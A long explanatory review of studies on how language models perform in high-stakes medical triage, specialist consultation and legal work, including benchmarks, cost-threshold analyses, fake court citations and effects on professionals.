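CARE-Bench probably underestimates how often models ask questions. It classifies each reply by one main action, so a reply that opens with general advice and ends with three good questions may count as a failure to ask, although someone who feels dizzy may stop reading before reaching the questions. In the replication of the ChatGPT Health study, 37 per cent of prose answers included at least one direct question. Hua and colleagues also limited replies to 300 tokens, which may have affected 9 per cent of them. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified the replies, and a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee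 reviewed the cases, rather than experienced emergency doctors.

### Questions that family doctors send to specialists

Many difficult cases are not urgent. When a patient's symptoms or test results don't fit a familiar pattern, a family doctor may send a written question to a specialist, who answers from the records. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a benchmark from 100 such requests at Stanford Health Care, ten in each of ten specialties, with details changed to protect the patients. They revised and expanded the study in 2026.

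For each case, the researchers listed things a doctor might plausibly do, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up visit. The lists contained 4,249 actions in total. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action on a scale from clearly harmful to clearly needed. A model could make an error by recommending a harmful action or omitting a needed one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated its potential harm as severe.

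One case concerned a woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted badly to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead more slowly, with other drugs to prevent a reaction. The researchers cite Gemini's answer as an example of a weaker response.

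In May and June 2026, researchers tested 20 recent language models and four medical tools that search the clinical literature. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. The medical search tools had the lowest rates. The tests don't cover models released later that year.

Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. The weakest system's rate was about a third lower, and the best system's was over 90 per cent lower. Doing nothing is a weak comparison, because in practice the patient would have had the family doctor's judgement and, after a wait, the specialist's. But the figure does show that refusing to answer difficult medical questions isn't automatically safe.

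More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. These are harder to catch than strange recommendations, because a fluent plan made up of sensible steps looks complete even when a crucial test is missing.

Some of the omissions may be less serious than the figure suggests. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which the model may have left to the doctor asking the question. General-purpose models did better when asked for a complete plan, so they could give at least some of the missing advice. Wu and colleagues say their rates describe these selected cases and shouldn't be read as rates of harm to real patients.

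The main NOHARM score weights each action by the harm at stake, counting 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Suppose a patient needs one action whose omission could cause severe harm, two whose omission could cause moderate harm and five minor ones. A plan that leaves out only the first covers seven of the eight actions, or 88 per cent, but only 21 of the 45 weighted points, or 47 per cent. The full score also penalises harmful recommendations, so a model can't do well just by listing every possible test.

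The models were also sensitive to details that shouldn't have mattered. Specialists approved ten variations of each case that changed details, such as adding an item to the patient's medical history, without changing the right advice. Every model scored worse on the altered cases, but the medical search tools' scores fell less than those of the general-purpose models.

### Doctors who left out good suggestions

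Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized trial with 101 American physicians, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. For two cases, the doctor could use the internet and medical references but no AI. For another two, the researchers supplied a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the last two, the doctor could use anything, including commercial AI tools. Because every doctor worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between doctors are unlikely to explain the results.

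The doctors scored modestly higher on average when they had access to AI. Some never used it, and those who did showed a larger advantage, but this second comparison is weaker evidence because doctors chose whether to use the AI and may have used it more on certain kinds of case.

Even with AI, the doctors scored below many of the systems working alone. The chat records show that this was partly because the doctors often left appropriate actions suggested by GPT-5.4 out of their plans. The conversations averaged only 1.8 messages from the doctor, and longer ones didn't lead to better plans.

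The doctors also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' plans and GPT-5.4's contributions to the chats. For example, if a case calls for ten actions, and the doctor lists six of them and the model seven, with four in common, they have nine between them. The combined plans were only scored afterwards, and doctors can't accept everything a model suggests, because some suggestions are wrong. But the combined plans scored higher even though the score penalised harmful recommendations.

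A written plan is only part of a doctor's work, and the scoring favours plans that spell everything out. A doctor may leave out routine counselling because it seems obvious, or drop a suggestion after weighing it against the patient's other problems. The instructions asked for completeness, though, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The result is strong evidence that giving doctors a capable model isn't enough to get its best advice into their plans. It is weaker evidence that a model could replace the doctor, because nobody measured patient outcomes.

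Having a model from another company review an answer worked better than having a model review its own, by an average of 2.6 points. The gains depended on a strong final reviewer, and a weak one could make a good plan worse.

### Critical points and trivial ones

A small study suggests that models are more likely to miss the most important parts of an answer, but the way the researchers chose the cases exaggerates the pattern. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five difficult cases written by practising clinicians. The clinicians also wrote ideal answers and broke them into 184 criteria, each weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). The models met 80 to 90 per cent of the trivial criteria but only 32 to 42 per cent of the critical ones. All three models missed the same 55 of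 the 108 critical criteria.

Several of the errors resemble a pull towards the usual answer. One patient had come into hospital with heart failure, but a blood marker of strain on the heart had since fallen by almost half. All three models kept to the original explanation despite this evidence against it. Another patient was pregnant with twins and had both asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Labetalol is a standard treatment for pre-eclampsia but can narrow the airways of someone with asthma. The models ruled it out, following a simple warning that covers most patients with asthma. The clinician wanted them to assess how severe this patient's asthma was and weigh the two risks.

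There were only ten trivial criteria, so a rate of 80 per cent means that a model met eight of them. Among the more important criteria, success rates did not fall steadily as weight increased. The models met 27 to 45 per cent of the criteria with a weight of 3, 24 to 38 per cent of those with a weight of 4, and 32 to 42 per cent of the critical ones. The contrast is therefore between the trivial criteria and all the rest. The models' near-perfect results on style and following instructions suggest that many of the trivial criteria were about presentation.

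The researchers also kept a case only if the three models averaged less than 60 per cent on it. Critical criteria carry about 70 per cent of the total weight, so models could rarely score that low without missing many of them. The pregnancy case accounts for 33 of the 55 critical points that all three models missed. In the other four cases, all three missed the same 22 of 70 critical points, or 31 per cent. The models worked without search or other tools and had one chance to answer. The study is good evidence that these three models could write a polished plan without its most important step, but not of how often they do so in ordinary practice.

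### Rare diseases

None of these studies compares models with specialists on rare diseases, which would be the clearest medical test of the claim that models fail on unusual cases. NOHARM comes closest, because its questions were hard enough for a doctor to ask for help. But the doctors in its trial were generalists, and the specialists only set the standard for marking the answers. A model that beats a family doctor on a kidney question may still do worse than a kidney specialist. The cases also may not have involved rare diseases, since they came from the specialties that Stanford's doctors consulted most often, and common diseases can puzzle a family doctor too.

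Wu and colleagues note that models have already reached the top of the scale on published sets of diagnostic puzzles. These puzzles are easier than practice in one respect, because whoever writes up a case knows the diagnosis and tends to include the details that point to it, and the solver knows to expect something unusual. In a patient's actual record, the important symptom may be hard to find among years of irrelevant notes.

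A test that includes only patients with rare diseases also does not measure how often a model raises false alarms in people without them. Suppose a disease affects one in 10,000 of the people who describe certain symptoms. A model recognises it 99 per cent of the time and wrongly suggests it to 1 per cent of everyone else. The model would score 99 per cent on a test of patients who all have the disease. Among 10,000 people with those symptoms, it would find the one real case and wrongly suggest the disease to about 100 others. A specialist who recognised the disease only 90 per cent of the time but raised one false alarm per 10,000 people would score lower on the test but be far more useful in a clinic, provided that a delayed diagnosis did little harm.

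The medical search tools' results on NOHARM give some reason to expect that search would help with rare diseases. But those tools also have instructions written for medical work, so search may not be the only reason for their lead. A fair test would give a model and specialists in the disease the same unedited records, including many from patients whose common illnesses resemble the rare one. It would count delayed diagnoses and harm from unnecessary tests as well as correct answers.

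## Do dangerous errors come from missing knowledge or from unstated priorities?

A chatbot that tells someone with an emergency to wait may have underestimated the danger, or it may have estimated the danger correctly and still advised waiting because its instructions didn't specify how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary trip to hospital. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue that unstated priorities explain much of ChatGPT Health's failure to send emergency patients to hospital. If they are right, developers could prevent many dangerous errors by changing an instruction, without teaching the model more medicine.

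### From a probability to a decision

Triage combines an estimate with a value judgement. The estimate is the probability *p* that the patient needs emergency care. The value judgement is *c*, how many times worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital needlessly.

If a needless visit costs 1 unit, a missed emergency costs *c* units. Sending the patient to hospital has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, because the visit is needless with that probability. Advising the patient to wait has an expected cost of *cp*. Hospital is the better choice when *cp* is greater than 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

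p > 1/(1 + c)

Suppose a patient has a 20 per cent chance of having an emergency. The best advice then depends on the cost ratio.

| Cost ratio | Send to hospital above | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of hospital | Better advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.8 | Wait |
| 5 | 17% | 1.0 | 0.8 | Hospital |
| 10 | 9% | 2.0 | 0.8 | Hospital |

The advice changes at a ratio of 4, so two doctors who both put the risk at 20 per cent could give opposite advice without either being wrong about the medicine. No single ratio is correct, since a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic might reasonably choose different ones.

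### Asking for the estimate and the decision separately

Yamin and colleagues reused the cases from the ChatGPT Health experiment. For each case, they asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care now, without mentioning how bad either kind of error would be. In a separate query, they asked the same model whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no. They then found the probability threshold that best reproduced the model's decisions, and used it to calculate how heavily the model weighted a missed emergency relative to a needless visit. For example, a model that answers yes whenever its estimate is above 9 per cent behaves as if a missed emergency were ten times as bad as a needless visit.

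They also repeated the yes-or-no question with seven stated cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5-mini (which reportedly powers ChatGPT Health), at three reasoning settings each.

The main analysis covered 64 emergency cases and 512 non-emergencies. It left out 384 cases in which the original doctors had accepted either the emergency department or an appointment within 48 hours.

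### Good ranking, different defaults

The researchers used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well each model's probabilities separated emergencies from other cases. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The four models in the main comparison scored between 0.95 and 0.99. When the researchers added the borderline cases and counted them as emergencies, the scores fell to between 0.88 and 0.94.

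ChatGPT Health caught 48 per cent of the emergencies and sent about 10 per cent of the other patients to hospital. Other models in the comparison, given no stated priority, caught 94 to 100 per cent of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28 per cent.

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people who ask for advice are having an emergency. At those rates, ChatGPT Health would catch about five of them and send 99 people without an emergency to hospital. The other models would catch nine or ten and send between 119 and 277 people without one. Each extra emergency caught would mean between 4 and 40 more needless visits. More medical knowledge can't settle whether catching those emergencies justifies the extra visits.

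### What happens when the prompt states the costs

Stating a cost ratio of five or ten raised the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught by roughly 50 per cent, without increasing needless referrals. Across the models, changing the ratio could raise detection to nearly 100 per cent, but with more false alarms.

Some models followed the instruction much better than others. With reasoning on, the GPT and DeepSeek models stayed close to the requested ratio over most of the range. With reasoning off or at its minimum, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the instruction. The Claude models moved in the right direction at every setting but not far enough, especially when the requested ratio was extreme, such as 100.

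A hospital can ask the model for only the probability and have ordinary software apply the threshold, rather than rely on the model to follow such an instruction. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing that threshold from a sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed, because most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. If a model gives 10 per cent for patients whose real risk is 20 per cent, a hospital that wants to act at a real risk of 20 per cent would set the threshold at 10 per cent.

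Asking a model for its priorities is much less useful than inferring them from its decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested older models, including GPT-5, on four other diagnostic tasks. The cost ratios that models reported matched only 24 to 60 per cent of their decisions, while ratios inferred from their behaviour matched 61 to 82 per cent. Telling a model the costs sometimes moved its decisions the wrong way, including in an eighth of the settings even for GPT-5 with high reasoning. Giving a model the correct probability also made it less likely to defer the decision. This apparent change in priorities fits poorly with the theory, which treats the estimate and the priority as separate.

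### What a cautious threshold leaves unexplained

Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that priorities don't explain the whole gap. Giving more weight to missed emergencies normally helps a tool catch more of them, but also produces more false alarms. ChatGPT Health, however, caught fewer emergencies than would have been possible using GPT-5-mini's probabilities at the same false-alarm rate. A higher threshold for sending people to hospital can't explain that part of the shortfall.

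The results for individual illnesses support the same conclusion. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in 22 of 32 responses about Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness of one side of the face that the doctors thought could wait a day or two, but in only four of 32 responses about the asthma attack. If the tool had ranked these patients as the doctors did and simply had a high threshold for sending people to hospital, it would have sent the asthma patient more often. Bell's palsy can look like a stroke, so ChatGPT Health may have been responding to a familiar emergency. Giving a missed stroke a higher cost ratio than a missed asthma attack could justify this pattern, but then a single ratio would no longer describe the tool's behaviour.

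A high AUROC doesn't rule out a ranking error of this kind, because the emergencies covered only asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and a model ranks every ketoacidosis case above all the non-emergencies but ranks every asthma case below the top tenth of non-emergencies and above the rest. Its AUROC is 0.95, the average of 1 and 0.9. Yet any threshold that flags fewer than 10 per cent of non-emergencies misses every asthma case.

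Nobody can now check these explanations on the original product, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI never published its instructions. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a release to American users on 23 July, six months after the experiment. Of the models that Yamin and colleagues tested, GPT-5-mini came closest to ChatGPT Health's published decisions, but they asked it a yes-or-no question, while ChatGPT Health had chosen among four levels of urgency. The models they tested also leaned towards safety by default, judged against the models' own probabilities. The product's apparent reluctance may therefore have come from its hidden instructions or from the four-level question.

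### Danger signs that don't change the advice

Models sometimes mention the right danger signs and still give the wrong advice. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a patient with heart disease who reported chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms fitted anxiety, listed the signs of a heart emergency, and advised emergency care only if one of them appeared. Clinicians judged this a mistake because the advice to get urgent help should have come first.

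In cancer cases, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that models named the correct next step in their reasoning but didn't choose it in 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of items. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate, but mainly because it committed to an action more readily, often the wrong one.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, looked for unused information inside Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. The model's answers caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45 per cent) in a set of 400 patient messages. But a simple classifier trained on its internal activity separated hazards from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers tried four ways of using such signals to correct the answers. The most successful fixed 24 per cent of the missed hazards but undid 6 per cent of the correct detections.

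The classifier's score probably overstates what the model could recognise. Doctors invented 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless messages came from real patients. A classifier that could only tell invented messages from real ones would score about 0.83. The result also shows only that the information was present, not that the model had a usable estimate of danger.

The form of the answer can also matter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. It recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 where it had to pick a letter. Missing knowledge can't explain that difference, and the researchers hadn't changed the stated priorities. The effect isn't consistent, since free-text answers did worse on the original study's emergencies.

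*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on three small open models, traced part of the effect to the last step, when the models chose a letter. A classifier could identify emergencies almost perfectly from the models' internal activity as they processed the case, whatever the question format, but the emergency signal was weaker at that last step.

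### How to tell the explanations apart

When a model misses an emergency, the most useful evidence is the probability it gave to that emergency. If it put the risk at 20 per cent but advised waiting, its priorities are a likely cause of the error. An estimate of 1 per cent means it failed to recognise the danger, which could be due to scarce training data or a misleading detail in the case.

Changing the cost ratio can correct a model's advice even when the error came from its risk estimate, so the correction doesn't prove that the priorities were wrong. Suppose a patient's real risk is 20 per cent, the hospital wants a cost ratio of 5, and the model estimates the risk at 10 per cent. The threshold is 17 per cent, so the model advises waiting. Telling it to use a ratio of 10 lowers the threshold to 9 per cent and produces the right advice, but only by compensating for the underestimate. To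 detect this, researchers have to compare the model's probabilities with how often such patients need emergency care.

A direct test of the scarce-data explanation would compare equally urgent illnesses that differ greatly in how often they appear in training text. If scarcity is the cause, models should give the less documented emergencies lower probabilities, and changing the cost ratio should recover fewer of them. Neither the original experiment nor the reanalysis made this comparison. Asthma and ketoacidosis are both well documented, so the high AUROC is evidence against scarcity as the explanation for errors on those two illnesses, but it is little evidence about rare ones.

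Some evidence suggests that recognizing warning signs still matters. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* scored 50 answers per model to high-risk questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 identified all the warning signs in 44 answers and understated the urgency in four. Grok 4.1 identified them all in 34 and understated the urgency in 11. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell between them on both measures. These results are consistent with models missing emergencies partly because they miss warning signs, but three models are too few to establish this.

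Models may also rank real patients less accurately than patients in tidy written cases. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) built simulated conversations from real emergency department records and asked models to predict the urgency level, from one to five, that staff had assigned. GPT-5.6 averaged an AUROC of 0.71 and Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.76. These scores aren't directly comparable with 0.95, because the task was harder than a yes-or-no decision and the models saw the conversation without the separate record of initial measurements. But if the AUROC in practice is closer to 0.75, each extra emergency caught by lowering the threshold will bring many more false alarms than it would at 0.95.

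### Errors that no threshold can repair

A threshold can't separate patients to whom the model gives the same probability. Suppose ten of 1,000 patients have an emergency. The model gives eight of them a probability above 50 per cent. The other two have a disease that it doesn't account for, so it gives them 1 per cent, the same as 600 patients with minor complaints. At cost ratios of 5 and 10, the threshold is too high to include these two. At a ratio of 99, the threshold falls to 1 per cent and both go to hospital, but so do the 600 with minor complaints.

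Information the patient never mentions causes a similar problem. Someone who has bumped their head may not think to say that they take a blood thinner, which makes bleeding in the skull more likely. Without that fact, the model may estimate the risk at 2 per cent instead of 20. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that pretraining teaches models to continue from what is in a text, not to notice what is missing. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, models that interviewed simulated patients obtained only 58 to 68 per cent of the available facts in ten rounds of questions. The remedy is to ask a better question, because no cost ratio can supply the missing fact.

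Asking models how confident they are doesn't reliably expose these errors. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79 per cent when its advice was right and 76 per cent when it was wrong, according to the *Peer Review File*. After the researchers adjusted for case difficulty, confidence did not predict accuracy. In the psychiatric cases that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested, 96 per cent of all confidence ratings were "high".

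Sending more people to hospital helps with an unrecognised disease only because the doctors there may find it. A treatment plan often gets no such second check. Most of the severe errors on the questions that family doctors sent to specialists were omissions, and weighting some errors more heavily than others affects only the choice among actions already being considered. If the model doesn't list the blood test a patient needs, treating missed diagnoses as ten times as bad may lead it to order more of the tests it has listed, but not the missing one.

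## What happens in law when the answer is not a common one?

Suppose two friends from Nebraska are driving through Kansas when one of them crashes and badly injures the other. A court values the passenger's pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska has no cap. If the passenger sues in Wyoming, the judge must apply the law of the place where the accident happened, so the cap applies. A judge in South Dakota would apply the law of the state with the closest connection to the case, here the friends' home state, and the passenger would get the full amount. The $500,000 difference depends on which rule is used in the state where the passenger sues, and that can't be inferred from how most states treat car accidents.

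Many legal answers depend on details. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that citing a real case doesn't make a legal claim reliable. The case has to support that claim in the right jurisdiction, on the right date and at the right stage of the proceedings. A model that gives the usual answer can get any of these wrong. In a lawsuit, the other side's lawyers are also paid to look for the weakest point, so a single mistake can lose the case even if everything else is right.

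### Exam questions and local law

Bar exams mostly test general rules, which textbooks repeat. GPT-4 beat the average candidate on the multiple-choice part of the American exam, although a more conservative conversion of its marks put it near the middle of all candidates (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, 2025). *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* reports that models that do well on such exams often invent answers about local statutes, lower courts' procedural rules and rarely cited cases. In a 2024 study of questions about federal court cases, the rate of invented answers ranged from 58 per cent for GPT-4 to 88 per cent for Llama 2 (cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, 2026).

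Those models are long out of date, but later ones showed a similar gap. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked the statutes and precedents that models, including OpenAI's o3, mentioned in their essays. About 67 per cent of mentions of precedents were invented or wrong, compared with 15 per cent for statutes. Models made fewer such errors when the prompt included the text of the law. The gap fits the earlier account of rarely stated facts, since a statute probably appears in far more documents than a typical court decision.

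Recent amendments cause a different problem, because the old rule may be better documented than the new one. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI in early 2026 on 60 short disputes under Indian contract law. The three systems were right 80 to 100 per cent of the time on how people form a contract. Ten other disputes mainly concerned a 2018 amendment about specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract instead of paying compensation. Judges could previously refuse such orders at their discretion, but now they must normally grant them. ChatGPT scored 70 per cent on these ten disputes, Perplexity 60 and Meta AI 50.

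John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments outweighed the amendment in the training data, which they couldn't inspect. With only ten disputes, each verdict changes a system's score by ten percentage points. Some of the law was also unsettled, because in late 2024 India's Supreme Court withdrew its ruling on whether the amendment covers older contracts. Perplexity searches the web before it answers and still got four wrong, so access to current law wasn't enough. Across all 60 disputes, Meta AI gave 19 wrong verdicts with a stated confidence of at least nine out of ten. The prompt may have encouraged this confidence by telling each system to rule like a Supreme Court judge.

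### The Polish appeal chamber exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates for membership must already have passed a professional legal exam and have at least five years' experience. Karp and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model, on the 2025 exam. Each model had one attempt and the same time limits as the human candidates. The models could search past judgments and legal commentary, while the human candidates had to rely on memory.

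The first part was 50 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 got 74 per cent right and Bielik 70. Claude had time to answer only 30 questions, because of limits on how fast the team could send requests, and got 20 right. The examiners had expected more than 90 per cent.

In the second part, candidates had two hours to write a judgment on a described case. A pass required 50 marks out of 100 and no fundamental errors. All three models scored below 50 and made fundamental errors. The team also had the 2024 model GPT-4o mark the same judgments.

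| Model | Total from the judges | Total from GPT-4o | Legal provisions, judges (out of 30) | Legal provisions, GPT-4o (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4.1 confused the content of a company's bid with the documents supporting it, and so analysed a problem that wasn't in the case. Claude reached a largely correct outcome but cited articles that don't exist and misjudged procedural deadlines. Bielik gave its judgment a date earlier than that of the appeal. The judges also faulted GPT-4.1 and Claude for the size of the panel deciding the case, but the published reasons conflict on whether the case needed one member or three.

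The models had done much better at routine reading. When the team tested GPT-4.1 on 101 earlier cases, it was about 98 per cent accurate at extracting details such as filing dates and fees, which are mostly stated in the file. In the exam, it had to decide which provisions governed the facts and explain why, and it earned no marks for that.

GPT-4o had the marking scheme and a correct analysis of the case, yet it gave every model 28 out of 30 for legal provisions where the judges gave zero. It came much closer to the judges on style and language. The texts looked sound to the judges at first glance, and they found the faults on closer reading. This is a good reason to distrust legal benchmarks whose model graders nobody has compared with lawyers, though one exam case and an old grader can't show how a 2026 model would mark legal essays.

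### Tests in which models beat lawyers

On ordinary research questions, AI tools have done better than lawyers on average. *VLAIR* (2025), a study by the benchmarking company Vals AI, tested three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT in July 2025 on 200 questions that large law firms had written about American law. Practising lawyers answered the same questions and could use anything except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The tools scored 74 to 78 per cent and the lawyers 69. These scores combine accuracy, the quality of the sources and presentation, so they aren't the percentage of answers that were correct.

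The tools' average score was higher than the lawyers' on 150 of the questions. The lawyers scored higher on four of the ten question types and had fewer zeros, although technical faults caused some of the tools' zeros. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction than on the rest, and only ChatGPT did equally well on both.

The tools had mixed results on uncommon points. One question was about the remedy California gives when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised that this was about selling securities and scored 100 per cent. The tools scored between 3 and 80 per cent, and some answered as if the question were about real estate, probably the more familiar meaning of "broker". Another question was about which states require hospitals to use a standard form for financial assistance. None of the specialist tools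 found Colorado's law, so none could report its recent repeal, but the lawyers scored only 55 per cent. The tools scored at least 80 per cent, and the lawyers 18, on whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over non-profit organisations. It generally does not, but the lawyers had failed to explain the exceptions.

Vals AI also made the research easier by specifying the jurisdiction in each question. The lawyers in its study came from one firm and represented average practice, so the study doesn't compare the tools with leading specialists. *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the study didn't include the market-leading research products.

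Models can also apply an unusual rule very reliably when they are given its text. The car crash at the start of this section comes from an experiment in which 61 American federal judges had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law. The judges had up to 50 minutes, both sides' arguments and the full text of the sources. They chose the legally correct state 52 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same task in eight versions, varying the court, the place of the accident and which party deserved more sympathy. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both chose correctly every time.

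Some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate, because South Dakota's test leaves room for discretion. The task also had only two possible answers and required no research. Still, the result is strong evidence against the idea that models always fall back on the most common rule. Posner and Saran found that only older models without extended reasoning did slightly worse than the judges. GPT-4.1 is such a model, which may explain some of its trouble with the Polish exam.

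### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed many documents that cite cases no court ever decided. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About two-thirds are American, according to October figures from Vaquill (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in the same month.

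The number of new cases has fallen from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't many cases "all things considered". With few exceptions, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore misses fakes that nobody caught. It also gives little information about contracts and letters of advice, where no opposing lawyer checks the citations.

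Better models can't be the whole explanation. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight models 92 requests for legal documents. Each model had been ChatGPT's free default at some point between 2023 and 2025. Around 25 per cent of the citations from early versions were fake. The rate fell to 1.2 per cent for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.6 per cent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

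Even the lowest of these rates matters in a document with many citations. If a brief has 15 citations and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is fake is 17 per cent at the GPT-4o rate and 64 per cent at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. Half the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times elsewhere, while the median for one version of GPT-4o was 105. Using less famous cases can improve an argument, but it also makes the citations harder to check.

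Courts have responded with heavier penalties after finding that lighter ones didn't deter people. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck two fictitious cases from a criminal appeal, along with the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer denied using AI to write the passage. The court didn't decide where the cases had come from, because lawyers must check their citations wherever they come from.

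### Real cases cited for the wrong law

A false claim about a real case is harder to notice than an invented case. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer who chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI used an AI tool to revise a brief. The brief cited real decisions but attributed invented quotations and rulings to them. Brinsa recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that when the other side objected, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions in place. The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself.

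Liu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could catch both kinds of error. They planted mistakes in excerpts from real briefs written before 2022 and added false case summaries that older models had produced. An agent running GPT-5 found 84 per cent of the errors, including 83 per cent of the misstated rulings and 95 per cent of the altered quotations. It found only 53 per cent of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack them. About six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Roughly a quarter of the citations in the test contained errors, so the proportion of false alarms would probably be higher in a careful lawyer's brief, where errors are much rarer. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 raised far fewer false alarms but found only 63 per cent of the errors.

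Looking up a citation usually exposes an invented case, but a missing entry doesn't prove that the case is fake. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup failed to find in CourtListener, a free database of American decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66 per cent of them, and GPT-5 flagged 25 per cent.

The planted errors were also simpler than many real disputes about what a case means. A brief can quote a decision accurately and still mislead the court if the decision isn't binding there, or if its facts differ in an important way from those of the current case. Someone has to judge whether the difference changes the result, and opposing lawyers often disagree about that in good faith. A later court may also have overruled the decision, and CourtListener doesn't record overrulings.

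## How should high-stakes professions use these models?

Language models have helped the weakest workers most in routine jobs such as customer support, where the employer already knows what a good answer looks like. The best workers have gained less, and in one large experiment the best-rated workers did worse with an assistant. In a hospital or a law firm, the average gain matters less than the assistant's worst errors. The harm from those errors depends on whether anyone catches them and can repair the damage.

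### Who gains from an assistant

The best-known early evidence comes from a study of 5,179 customer support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that a conversational assistant made the agents more productive, but the gains went mainly to newer and less skilled agents, and the most skilled got no significant help. The less skilled agents also began to write more like the skilled ones, which suggests that the assistant was passing on the habits of good agents.

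A worker gains from always following advice only if it is right more often than the worker would be. Suppose an assistant is right about 80 per cent of the time in refund disputes. An agent who is right 60 per cent of the time gains 20 percentage points by always following it, and an agent who is right 90 per cent of the time loses 10. The better agent could still benefit by spotting the assistant's mistakes, but that takes time and attention. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that performance can fall when people use AI for tasks beyond its abilities. Models have improved since then, so these results can't show which tasks are beyond them now.

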